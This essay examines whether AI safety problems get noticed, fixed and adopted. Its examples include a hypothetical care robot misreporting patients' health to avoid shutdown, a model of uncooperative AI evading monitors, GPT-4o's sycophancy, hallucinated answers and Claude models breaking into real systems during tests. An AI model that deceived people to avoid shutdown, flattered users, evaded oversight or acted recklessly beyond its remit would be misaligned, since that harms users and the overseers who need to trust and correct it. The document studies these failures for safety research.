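Several readers of the newsletter doubted that the chain would hold. One argued that machine-learning researchers patch problems without solving them, and gave the example of generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of image generator. These produced convincing pictures but left out whole classes of the images they had trained on. Researchers took a while to notice, and their fixes only partly worked. Shah answered that people who wanted a few good pictures may not have minded the missing ones, and asked for a case where a superficial fix had done real damage.

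The reader gave the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software was bad at telling real hazards from false alarms, and the engineers had patched this by making it wait briefly before emergency braking. Shah accepted that this counted against his position. He still thought patches were often sensible when the harm was small, and he expected people to do better with a problem that was both very bad and clearly real.

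The same reader doubted that a clear enough warning would come. The reader thought that only an accident on the scale of Chernobyl would change the field's habits, and that an AI capable of causing one would already be close to causing something irreversible. Shah thought a much smaller accident would be enough, such as a care robot reporting that its patients were fine to avoid being shut down, until one of them died. The reader then pointed to a real algorithm that had misdirected extra medical care for many patients because its designers had given it a poor objective. Shah hadn't heard of it, which somewhat supported the reader's view that smaller accidents wouldn't change the field's habits.

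Shah then revised his account of what would move people: a belief that very capable AI was near, and an example of an AI deliberately causing a problem while knowing that people didn't want it. This is a stricter condition for n than a written-up accident. For some problems, which the researcher Wei Dai calls illegible, there may never be such a clear sign.

Shah had argued that racing is a bad choice for each competitor, because it brings a little more power but a higher chance of extinction. One objection was that most of the harm would fall on other countries and future generations, so competitors would take less care than they should. Shah agreed, and said this was why he worked on the problem. But he thought the right level of risk was probably below 1%, so a risk could be many times too high and still be only 10%.

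Another reader compared AI companies with energy companies, many of which had played down the dangers of a profitable product. Shah thought the cases differed because climate change does little to energy executives personally, while an AI catastrophe would reach everyone. He added that conversations with governance researchers that week had made him less optimistic about races, though he wasn't sure by how much.

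One developer might also ignore a fix that everyone else has adopted. If each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of adopting it, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. With three developers, it is about 86%. Shah agreed that a single careless actor would be a serious danger after a sudden leap in AI ability. If progress was gradual, he expected the first human-level systems to need a lot of computing power, which would limit how many developers could build them before laptop versions became possible.

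Even gradual progress may leave too little time to fix a deep flaw. One reader imagined the whole field relying on one method of making AI safe, which begins to fail as systems become more capable. Everyone sees the failures mount over a couple of years, but the research needed for an alternative would take much longer. Noticing and effort are both high, yet s is close to zero because the research can't be finished in time. Shah found such cases plausible and gave them as the reason his estimate was 90% instead of 95% or 99%.

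### Getting a fix into use

Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he still thought catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, was plausible but not the default outcome. He still expected people to foresee many of the underlying problems and make progress on them.

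He also said this might fail once AI systems become powerful enough to take over, as he expected they would at some point. Safety methods tested on weaker systems will then have to work on systems that might behave well only until they could take over. The good behavior of existing models did little to reassure him, because the difficulties that had first worried him, such as supervising a system whose arguments people struggle to follow, basically hadn't appeared yet.

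The 2026 interview puts a new emphasis on adoption. An earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, had already pointed out that knowing how to align a model isn't enough, because a lab's managers also have to choose the right methods and be able to apply them. By 2026 Shah had a good deal of experience with this. Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages and following instructions, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others.

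Shah's team therefore has many more useful ideas than the company can put into the product at once. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised this as "The bottleneck is implementation, not ideas." Filters outside the model are easier to change, but Shah said they can't solve everything. If d were 0.3 instead of 0.7 in the first row of the table, finding an easier remedy would cut the harm by about four points instead of ten.

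His evidence on why people attempt fixes has also changed. DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their views on safety, and with about one exception they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. These are self-reports from one company's staff, but they suggest that *a* may rise as AI improves, even without the frightening accident that Shah and his readers argued about in 2020.

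Timing still limits what can be fixed. In the transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says his team often looks between three months and five years ahead. Such a team could start too late on a problem that takes ten years to solve, even if the problem eventually becomes obvious.

Shah expected AI to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up AI development, because the two kinds of work are very similar. He was less confident that governments would use AI to keep up. If he's right, technical fixes could become much easier to find, but fixes that need new rules or inspectors would still have to wait for a government to act.

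### A model of detecting and fixing misbehaviour

Shah's argument depends on people noticing misbehaviour even as AI systems become better at hiding it. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published David Johnston's mathematical model of this contest. The model tracks two kinds of AI labour used to build the next generation of AI, cooperative and uncooperative. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and passes the same tendency on to them.

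The uncooperative share starts at 5%. EleutherAI got this figure by taking the misbehaviour that developers observe, about 2.5% of tasks, and supposing that they see half of it. New uncooperative labour then comes from two sources. About 6% of cooperative effort goes wrong by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does. Fixes stop a fraction of both:

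new uncooperative labour = (1 − fraction fixed) × (leakage + reproduction)

The fraction fixed is the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers, multiplied by the share of covered misbehaviour that developers have a fix for. At the start this is 50% × 56% = 28%. The 50% is the link n. The 56% combines attempting, succeeding and adopting, and comes from five of Anthropic's reports on its models, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halved roughly every four months.

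Monitoring coverage can fall as well as rise. People and cooperative AI build monitoring tools, while uncooperative AI finds ways to evade them. EleutherAI's central guess is that a unit of uncooperative labour does twice as much for evasion as a unit of cooperative labour does for monitoring. Automation also creates more to monitor, even when no system is trying to hide anything. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so faster development would lead to the same changes sooner.

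With the central settings, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well over the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. It ends so high because by then monitoring covers only about a third of misbehaviour, and fixes stop about 19% of it, down from 28%.

A fix rate about six times higher would bring the uncooperative share below 10%, as would roughly three times as much monitoring. But even extremely fast fixing leaves the share near 8%, because developers can't fix what nobody has observed. For the same reason, a much better remedy in the table made a difference of only two points when people had a 0.2 chance of noticing the problem.

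These results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. The uncooperative share stays below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures, but this figure depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose for seven uncertain quantities, so it isn't a measured chance of success. The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says is untrue today but will become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread this way, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. But if the ability to spread varied over time, as few as 20% of the simulated futures might stay below 10%.

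There's some evidence that audits can miss misbehaviour. When Anthropic retested its older models with newer audits, it tended to find more misbehaviour than before, as EleutherAI's model predicts. But the newer audits also used different AI graders, and a stricter grader could produce a similar pattern.

The 25% is a business-as-usual estimate, because safety effort stays at a fixed share of the work whatever the monitors find. It therefore doesn't contradict Shah, who expects people to respond to bad news. The simulations do give some idea of how useful that news would be. At the point where AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, 60% of the simulated futures with observed misbehaviour no higher than today's go on to end well, compared with 29% of the others. When AI contributes five times as much as people, the figures are 79% and 22%. But every good path has a bad one with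 almost the same monitoring results, so a low reading never proves that things are going well.

### Where the chain held and broke in three cases

Three cases chosen to illustrate different links can't show how often AI problems in general get fixed. All three also became public, and problems that become public are probably easier to notice than most.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, endorsing their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been holding flattery in check. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and its other results looked good, so it released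 the update.

OpenAI missed the problem before the release but noticed it soon after. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and, after complaints from users, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The other steps were very likely to succeed, since OpenAI had a working version to go back to and controlled what ChatGPT ran. OpenAI also had time for a second attempt, which it would not have had if the update had done irreversible damage in its first two days.

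Undoing a three-day-old mistake had been easy, but a lasting remedy was harder to adopt. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported that flattering replies in its tests had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. But many users were attached to the old model and wanted it back, and the company returned it to paying subscribers within days. It didn't remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

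Chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how tests score models. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 70% sure of its answer, its expected score from answering is then 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points, so it should decline.

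OpenAI illustrated the point with a test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how far false answers would fall if test makers changed the scoring.

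Changing a scoring rule is technically simple, but getting the change adopted is harder. The people who run the tests have to make it, and they aren't the ones whose products give false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argued that adding separate tests for false answers wouldn't be enough while the main tests still rewarded guessing.

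Some test makers have moved in the proposed direction. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, released a test in November 2025 that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, and added it to its overall index of models in January 2026. The same index still included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known tests scored by the share of correct answers. Adoption was still partial at that point, and much of it was the kind of addition that the paper had called insufficient.

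The problem in the third case was even easier to fix. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them a live internet connection. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

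In these break-ins, the first step failed because nobody noticed the internet connection in time. The problem was about as tractable as a safety problem can be, since cutting the connection would have fixed it, but a forecaster who had lowered their estimate of the risk for that reason would have made a mistake.

Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems around them were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt at concealment. This recklessness is a separate problem, and people have now noticed it before any greater harm it might cause later. The incidents also come fairly close to the warning that Shah described in 2020, in which an AI causes a problem while knowing that people don't want it, except that these models had been told that nothing was real.

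Configuring a network correctly is much easier than training a model not to be reckless. Better checks on test environments should therefore greatly lower the forecast probability of another such break-in. They should lower the forecast of harm from reckless AI agents in general much less, because many users want their agents to have internet access.

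## When a fixable problem should come first

A remedy that nobody has applied does little to lower the forecast risk of a harm, but it may be an excellent use of the next $10 million. That depends on how much the additional work would reduce the risk. The same amount of work can reduce it a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much effort is already going into the problem.

### An S-shaped risk curve

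A simple formula for a risk curve is:

P(e) = 1 ÷ (1 + (e/h)^k)

In this model, the harm is certain if nobody works on it, and its probability approaches zero as effort grows. The parameter h is the effort that halves the risk, from 100% to 50%, and k sets how steeply the risk falls. On a graph where each step along the bottom multiplies effort by ten, the curve looks like a backwards S, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Nobody has fitted this curve to a real AI failure mode, and many real curves would start below 100% or level off above zero.

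To find the slope, write u for (e/h)^k, so that P = 1/(1 + u) and 1 − P = u/(1 + u). One more unit of effort raises u by about ku/e, and a small rise in u lowers P by 1/(1 + u)² times as much. Multiplying these gives:

−P′(e) = k × P × (1 − P) ÷ e

Raising effort by 1% means adding e/100 units, so the e cancels and the probability falls by k × P × (1 − P) percentage points. If k is 1, it falls by 0.25 points when the risk is 50%, which is about 25 times the fall of about 0.01 points when the risk is 1% or 99%.

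An easily fixable problem should come first only if enough of it is left to fix. When the probability of harm, P, is 99%, the work falls so far short of what the problem needs that a little more hardly helps. A little more work on a problem at 1% removes a good share of the remaining risk, but little risk remains. In terms of the three factors, importance is proportional to P, while tractability, the percentage of the remaining risk that 1% more effort removes, is k × (1 − P). A problem at 1% is therefore about a hundred times as tractable as one at 99% but about a hundredth as important, so equal percentage increases in effort lower both probabilities by the same amount.

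All this assumes that the steepness, k, is the same for every problem, but real problems differ. In the running example, A's 20% risk and tractability of 0.05 give a k of about 0.06, while B's 5% risk and tractability of 0.5 give a k of about 0.53. P × (1 − P) is more than three times as large for A, but k is over eight times as large for B. As a result, 1% more effort lowers B's probability about two and a half times as much as A's, at a quarter of the cost.

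Neglect can matter even more than this. Suppose h is $100 million, and compare failure modes on which people have already spent $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion.

| Spent so far | Risk if k = 1 | Fall from $1 million more | Risk if k = 3 | Fall from $1 million more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 91% | 0.8 points | 99.9% | 0.03 points |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.25 points | 50% | 0.75 points |
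| $1 billion | 9% | 0.008 points | 0.1% | 0.0003 points |

With k = 1, early effort achieves the most. P × (1 − P) is the same at 9% as at 91%, but an extra $1 million raises effort by 10% on a problem where $10 million has been spent and by only 0.1% on one where $1 billion has been spent. The extra money therefore achieves a hundred times as much on the neglected problem.

With k = 3, extra money reduces the risk most in the middle of the curve, after about $79 million has been spent and the risk has fallen to 67%. An extra $1 million reduces the risk 25 times as much after $100 million has been spent as it does after $10 million. Neglect is a poor guide here because a neglected problem is still on the flat early part of the curve, where extra money reduces the risk very little.

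Extra resources may achieve little in the early stages of work on a problem. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gave the example of Covid vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of developing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would. If Robin Hanson is right that most effort on AI safety is wasted until the problem becomes clearer, extra early work in that field also achieves little.

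A problem whose curve starts flat can still be a good choice for some funders. Moving from $10 million to $100 million on the k = 3 curve costs $90 million and cuts the risk by 50 points. That averages about 0.55 points per million, some 18 times the reduction from the first extra million. A funder with $90 million might put this problem first, but one with $1 million should fund something else unless its grant would attract the rest of the money.

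### When a 50% risk is an average of two worlds

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI alignment is equally likely to be so easy that present efforts leave a 1% risk or so hard that they leave a 99% risk. The average risk is 50%, but each possibility is at a flat end of its own curve. With k = 1, raising effort by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01 points in either case, so the average also falls by 0.01 points. A 50% risk in the middle of a single curve would fall by 0.25 points.

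Doubling the effort would reduce the average only from 50% to 49.3%. If the 50% came from a single curve, doubling would reduce it to 33%. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of a catastrophe could therefore disagree by a factor of more than 20 about how much a larger programme would reduce it.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates on uncertainty in AI forecasts, put the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In an EA Forum exchange about the essay, one reader objected to assigning probabilities to probabilities. Another replied that this makes sense if one set of probabilities is about how hard alignment is and the other is about what people do. The second reader added that if there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 99%,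 extra work probably achieves little either way, assuming an S-shaped curve.

The objector accepted part of this, but asked how a 50% chance each of 1% and 99% differs from a 50% chance each of 27% and 73%, since both average to 50%. The difference doesn't matter to someone betting on doom, but it does to someone choosing where to work. P × (1 − P) is about 0.20 at 27% or 73%, compared with 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so a small increase in effort would achieve about 20 times as much in the 27% or 73% case.

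The essay compared the situation to buying a house with an estimated 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then says that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance of fire, and all others 1%. The obvious next step is to find out who wired the house. If Smith did, the owner should replace the wiring or sell, and otherwise the owner can save money on insurance. Bates likewise recommended that funders spend much more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

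The dangerous house differs from the alignment example because it has a remedy. If alignment is on the flat stretch at 99%, discovering this would be a reason to try something with a different curve, such as a new line of research or an agreement not to build the most dangerous systems. It wouldn't make a little more of the same research any more useful.

### How much tractability varies

Someone who has little idea how hard a problem is might assume that the effort required is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten doublings of present effort. Each doubling then has the same 10% chance of solving the problem, although the tenth takes 512 times as much additional effort as the first. These are called logarithmic returns, meaning that equal percentage increases in effort bring equal progress on average.

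Thomas Kwa relies on this assumption in the 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Kwa's baseline is a problem for which doubling the resources would be expected to solve 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable at all are easier than this. With a thousand times the resources, humanity would have much more than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis.

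At the other extreme, a single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Such problems are rarely also large and neglected, so most problems that people seriously consider should be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a hundredfold range. By comparison, size can vary by a factor of 100 million and neglectedness by a factor of a million on the scales 80,000 Hours uses.

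Kwa wrote this in response to a common argument about priorities. When someone says one problem is 300 times larger than another, someone else replies that it might also be 100 times less tractable. If the hundredfold range is right, that reply puts the two problems at opposite ends of it, which needs some evidence. Kwa's example of a 300-fold difference in size is AI and nuclear war. Many alignment researchers gave AI about a 30% chance of causing existential catastrophe, while Ord gave nuclear war roughly a 0.1% chance over the next century.

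AI failure modes often differ much less in size. If one has a 50% probability, another has a 5% probability, and both would do the same damage, the first has ten times the expected harm. A hundredfold range in tractability is more than enough to outweigh that difference, so the usual argument for putting large problems first doesn't determine the order of work within AI safety.

The range also depends on assuming logarithmic returns, which the S-shaped curve does not have. With k = 3 and h at $100 million, doubling spending from $10 million to $20 million lowers the risk by 0.7 points, while doubling from $100 million to $200 million lowers it by 39 points, over 50 times as much for the same problem. The reader who gave the vaccine example called logarithmic returns essentially an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption to drop once one knows something about how the problem works.

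Kwa gives several exceptions. One is clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard. The work is roughly proportional to the amount of rubbish, so the next load takes about the same work however much people have already removed. Another is teleportation, which may be physically impossible. Even if it is possible, nobody knows how to start, and Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs didn't work on it because they had no way to begin.

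One reader linked the last exception to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, had said it saw no promising way to approach the core problem. If that is correct, alignment could be far less tractable than the hundredfold range suggests, and more research of the existing kinds might not deserve priority, even though the problem is enormous.

Readers also disagreed about what to infer from past failure. One argued that a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success, and has run out of methods, could reasonably put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1%. Another, who was undecided, replied that the chance depends partly on whether the student can learn new methods. They thought a student who can might be the better comparison for alignment, which has an academic subfield working on it.

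Dividing by a very small e makes a very neglected problem look extraordinarily good to work on, but e may be small because something prevents people from working on it. For example, a reader who had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors could find no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money.

### Estimates for AI safety work

Apart from experts' ratings in surveys, there are few estimates of how much further work would reduce AI risk, and most are guesses. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculated the value of such work by multiplying the fraction of the expected future that would be lost to a failure of alignment by the "elasticity" of that loss to effort, then dividing by the amount of effort. These three terms correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness.

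Christiano thought that AI systems that don't try to do what their makers want might reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, and that many people working on the problem, with a good theoretical understanding of it, might cut that loss to 5%. He thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. He called this "a good deal", but also said that his numbers were very made up and that he would give different ones if asked again. His estimates didn't cover other dangers from AI.

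A thousandth of the reduction is each person's average share, but if returns diminish, the thousandth person contributes less. Suppose ten people already work on the problem, the risk is 10%, and each doubling of the workforce removes 10% of the remaining risk. Growing to 1,000 people takes between six and seven doublings and cuts the risk to about 5%, as in Christiano's estimate. The average newcomer then lowers the risk by about 1 in 20,000, but the eleventh person lowers it by about 1 in 700 and the thousandth by about 1 in 130,000.

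Estimating how much risk each doubling removes makes this difference explicit. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, traced this method to a comment on a 2022 EA Forum post, where someone suggested that each doubling might remove 5–10% of the remaining risk. Hazem, a first-year student choosing a career, used 5% but found no empirical basis for any figure.

The calculation assumes that a new researcher adds about 1.7 years of work, adjusted for inexperience, to a total of about 15,000 years. It also assumes that someone equally good would have done 70% of that researcher's work instead. On these assumptions, the researcher removes about one part in 400,000 of the remaining risk.

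The next step is to multiply by the risk level, which the post got wrong. Hazem used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate had been 25%, and in May 2026 Hazem added a correction saying that other numbers were probably wrong too. Replacing 0.75% with 25% raises the researcher's estimated effect on the probability of catastrophe from about one in 53 million to one in 1.6 million. Readers also questioned whether the effect is beneficial, since safety work that makes AI easier to sell could speed up its development.

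If each doubling of effort always cuts the risk by 5%, then work is also always more valuable when the risk is higher. The S-shaped curve gives nearly the same result when risks are low, but not when they are very high. At a 99% risk, the fixed percentage means that doubling the effort lowers the risk by about five percentage points. An S-shaped curve that also gives 5% per doubling at low risks lowers it by only about 0.05 points. People who are extremely pessimistic about AI should therefore be especially careful about using a tractability figure from optimists.

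Economists can put the same quantities into a cost-benefit calculation. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, derived a condition for the best level of spending:

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

Jones's cautious figures are a 1% risk over the next two decades, an elasticity of 0.01 (each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%), and a value of life of 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, so it would be worth spending a little under 2% of national income on reducing the risk.

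Jones then used a full risk curve, on which only part of the risk is removable and each further dollar removes less of it. In the central case, the risk without any spending is 1% over ten years, half of that is removable, and spending a year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national income every year. Halving the initial risk lowers that level to 8.3%. These results count only the welfare of people alive today.

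The result depends heavily on how well the spending works. By the same formula, if a year's national income would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones had no evidence to narrow this down, so he tried values from 0 to 99%. In most of the cases he considered, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income, but that partly reflects how he spread his guesses about effectiveness.

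### Working on a less likely scenario

If we prioritize work by its marginal value, the best work may be on a scenario that probably won't happen. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suggested this might be true of AI. He thought that the more gradual AI progress is, the more people should worry, relative to alignment failures, about general instability and what he called "bad attractor states", lasting bad conditions that society might drift into.

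But he also thought that alignment was probably the more tractable problem. Enough technical research would probably solve it, even if the amount needed is very large. Avoiding some bad attractor states might require stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and perhaps no amount of research could overcome the obstacles to building them. He therefore found it at least plausible that AI safety and governance researchers should ultimately focus on something like the classic scenario, in which a single system rapidly becomes very powerful, even if it isn't very likely compared with the others.

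Suppose a gradual slide into a bad state has a 30% probability, and doubling the present effort would remove 1% of that risk. A sudden loss of control has a 5% probability, and doubling the effort would remove 10% of it. If doubling takes the same resources in both cases and the outcomes are equally bad, doubling the work on loss of control lowers the probability of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the gradual slide.

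Garfinkel said he was somewhat uncomfortable with this conclusion, though he hadn't fully worked out his discomfort. He noted that even researchers who accepted it would do some work useful in several scenarios, and that working on present-day problems would help them build skills and a reputation. He was more comfortable saying that people should put more effort into assessing how likely the other dangers are and how much anyone could do about them.

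Technical research may look tractable because researchers are the ones judging it. The amount of research needed could also be so large that a few more people would make almost no difference. The conclusion holds only if additional work on alignment would produce relatively large gains at present levels of effort, and knowing that alignment can be solved doesn't establish this.

### When the size of the risk cancels out

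The loss L, treated as fixed so far, can vary for an existential catastrophe. It includes the value of the future humanity would otherwise have had, which is lower if other dangers may cut that future short. If three independent risks each have a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all three is 12.5%. Eliminating one 50% risk raises that chance to 25%, a gain of 12.5 points. Eliminating all three raises it to 100%.

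A reader of Rohin Shah's newsletter considered a more extreme case, in which AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each be certain to cause a catastrophe without further work. Solving only one or two would achieve nothing, but solving all three would be enormously valuable. The reader concluded that each group should work on the problem it is best suited to. That makes sense if the other groups are likely to succeed, but a group that expects them to fail has less reason to work on its own problem.

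The philosopher David Thorstad extends this reasoning over many centuries in *High risk, low reward*, beginning with a model he credits to Ord. Humanity faces a constant risk r of extinction in every century, each century it survives is worth v, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

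Now suppose that some work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it brings v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which add up to v/r. The value of the work is therefore:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out because a larger risk leaves more to prevent but also a shorter future to save. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and protects a future worth 5v, for a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points but protects a future worth 50v, so the gain is also 0.1v.

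In this model, a project's value depends only on the fraction of the risk it removes, not on the size of the risk. That fraction reflects tractability and neglectedness. If a project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is larger. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Thorstad aimed this argument at people who believe that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. On his simple model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life. He accepts that this may still be valuable, and that some changes to the model would raise the figure. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount v, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv/r, where r is the risk per century. If the work instead lowers the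 risk by a tenth in all future centuries, and the risk is 20% per century, it is worth five ninths of a century. In both cases, a higher risk makes the work less valuable.

The main reply is that the risk may be high for only a limited time, often called the "time of perils". If the risk drops after this century to a lower level, s per century, surviving this century is worth v/s instead of v/r. The work is then worth f × r × v/s, and r no longer cancels. With s at 0.1%, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth is worth two.

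However, the dangerous period has to be short. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% afterward, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Most of this value depends on r(1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century during the dangerous period and N is the number of centuries it lasts. This expression is greatest when r is 1/N. So if the danger lasts ten centuries, raising the estimated risk above 10% per century lowers the value of reducing it now, because humanity becomes less likely to survive the remaining dangerous centuries.

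Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, since future technology may be more dangerous than today's. He considers whether wiser institutions or greater wealth would reduce it. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the risks from AI and bioterrorism come mainly from new technology, not from consumption. He leaves aside whether AI itself might end the dangerous period, because he thought the argument raised too many questions for one paper.

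*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI is largely a transition risk, which people face while such systems are first being developed, rather than a risk that recurs every century, like an asteroid strike. Superintelligence might also turn out to be impossible, in which case it poses no risk. And if a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all competitors, it might suppress other existential risks too. The essay gives a 5–10% probability that some development of this kind will ensure humanity's long-term survival.

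A reader asked why the probability of a short period of danger shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%. The author replied that it was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low. Suppose the risk either stays at 20% per century or falls to 0.1% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v if the risk stays constant and 16v if it falls. The average is about 0.18v if the short danger has a 0.5% probability, 0.9v at 5%, and 8v at 50%. Even a small chance of lasting safety makes a large difference, but the result is nearly proportional to a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

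The same thing happens when people are unsure of the constant rate itself. The Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was too high by at least a factor of ten. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should put the chance of survival at about 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

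Thorstad's cancellation also doesn't apply for people who care only about those alive today. For them, the loss is roughly the same whether later centuries are safe or dangerous, as in Jones's calculation, so cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth ten times as much as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. Cutting the larger risk should come first unless it costs more than ten times as much.

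## When fixing a problem adds little or backfires

An easy problem can be a poor choice for the next $10 million if somebody else is about to solve it. In the running example, the remedy for failure mode B saves $1 billion on average. If there is a 60% chance that a company will buy the remedy anyway, a funder who pays for it makes a difference in only 40% of cases, so the expected saving falls to $400 million. That is still more than the $100 million saved by spending the money on A, assuming nobody else would do the work on A. A is the better choice only if the company's chance of paying is above 90%.

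The most tractable problems are often the ones that somebody else will solve, because others will also pay for a cheap remedy with an obvious benefit. When the funder pays, the company keeps the $10 million it would otherwise have spent. It might spend the money on another safety problem, or on releasing its product sooner, which could increase other risks.

### Wei Dai's argument

Earlier release is central to an argument by Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument concerns existential risk and has five steps:

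1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem looks unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while illegible problems remain.
3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner.
4. Sooner deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. Work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative expected value, much like work that makes AI more capable.

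Solving an illegible problem doesn't bring deployment forward, because no leader was waiting for the solution. But a company may never use a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise. Dai therefore gives the highest priority to making illegible problems legible, and thinks doing so is almost as good as solving them. Researchers and funders also tend to neglect these problems.

On this argument, direct work on a hidden problem goes from useful to harmful if somebody makes that problem visible while others stay hidden. Dai thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focused too much on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, although other serious problems would remain.

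Among legible problems, Dai included AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible ones are harder to illustrate, since many readers will dismiss any example as unreal. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists several:

- Human morality often comes from status games that amplify random parts of people's values, sometimes with frightening results.
- AI could give people power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and that power might corrupt their values.
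- AI systems could manipulate people, whether or not anyone intended it.
- After advanced AI arrives, very good coordination could favour ever larger organisations and concentrate power in them.

Dai felt somewhat hopeless about getting all the listed problems across to the relevant people. It might achieve more to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, and that basing decisions only on the ones they can see is very risky.

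### A fix offset by earlier release

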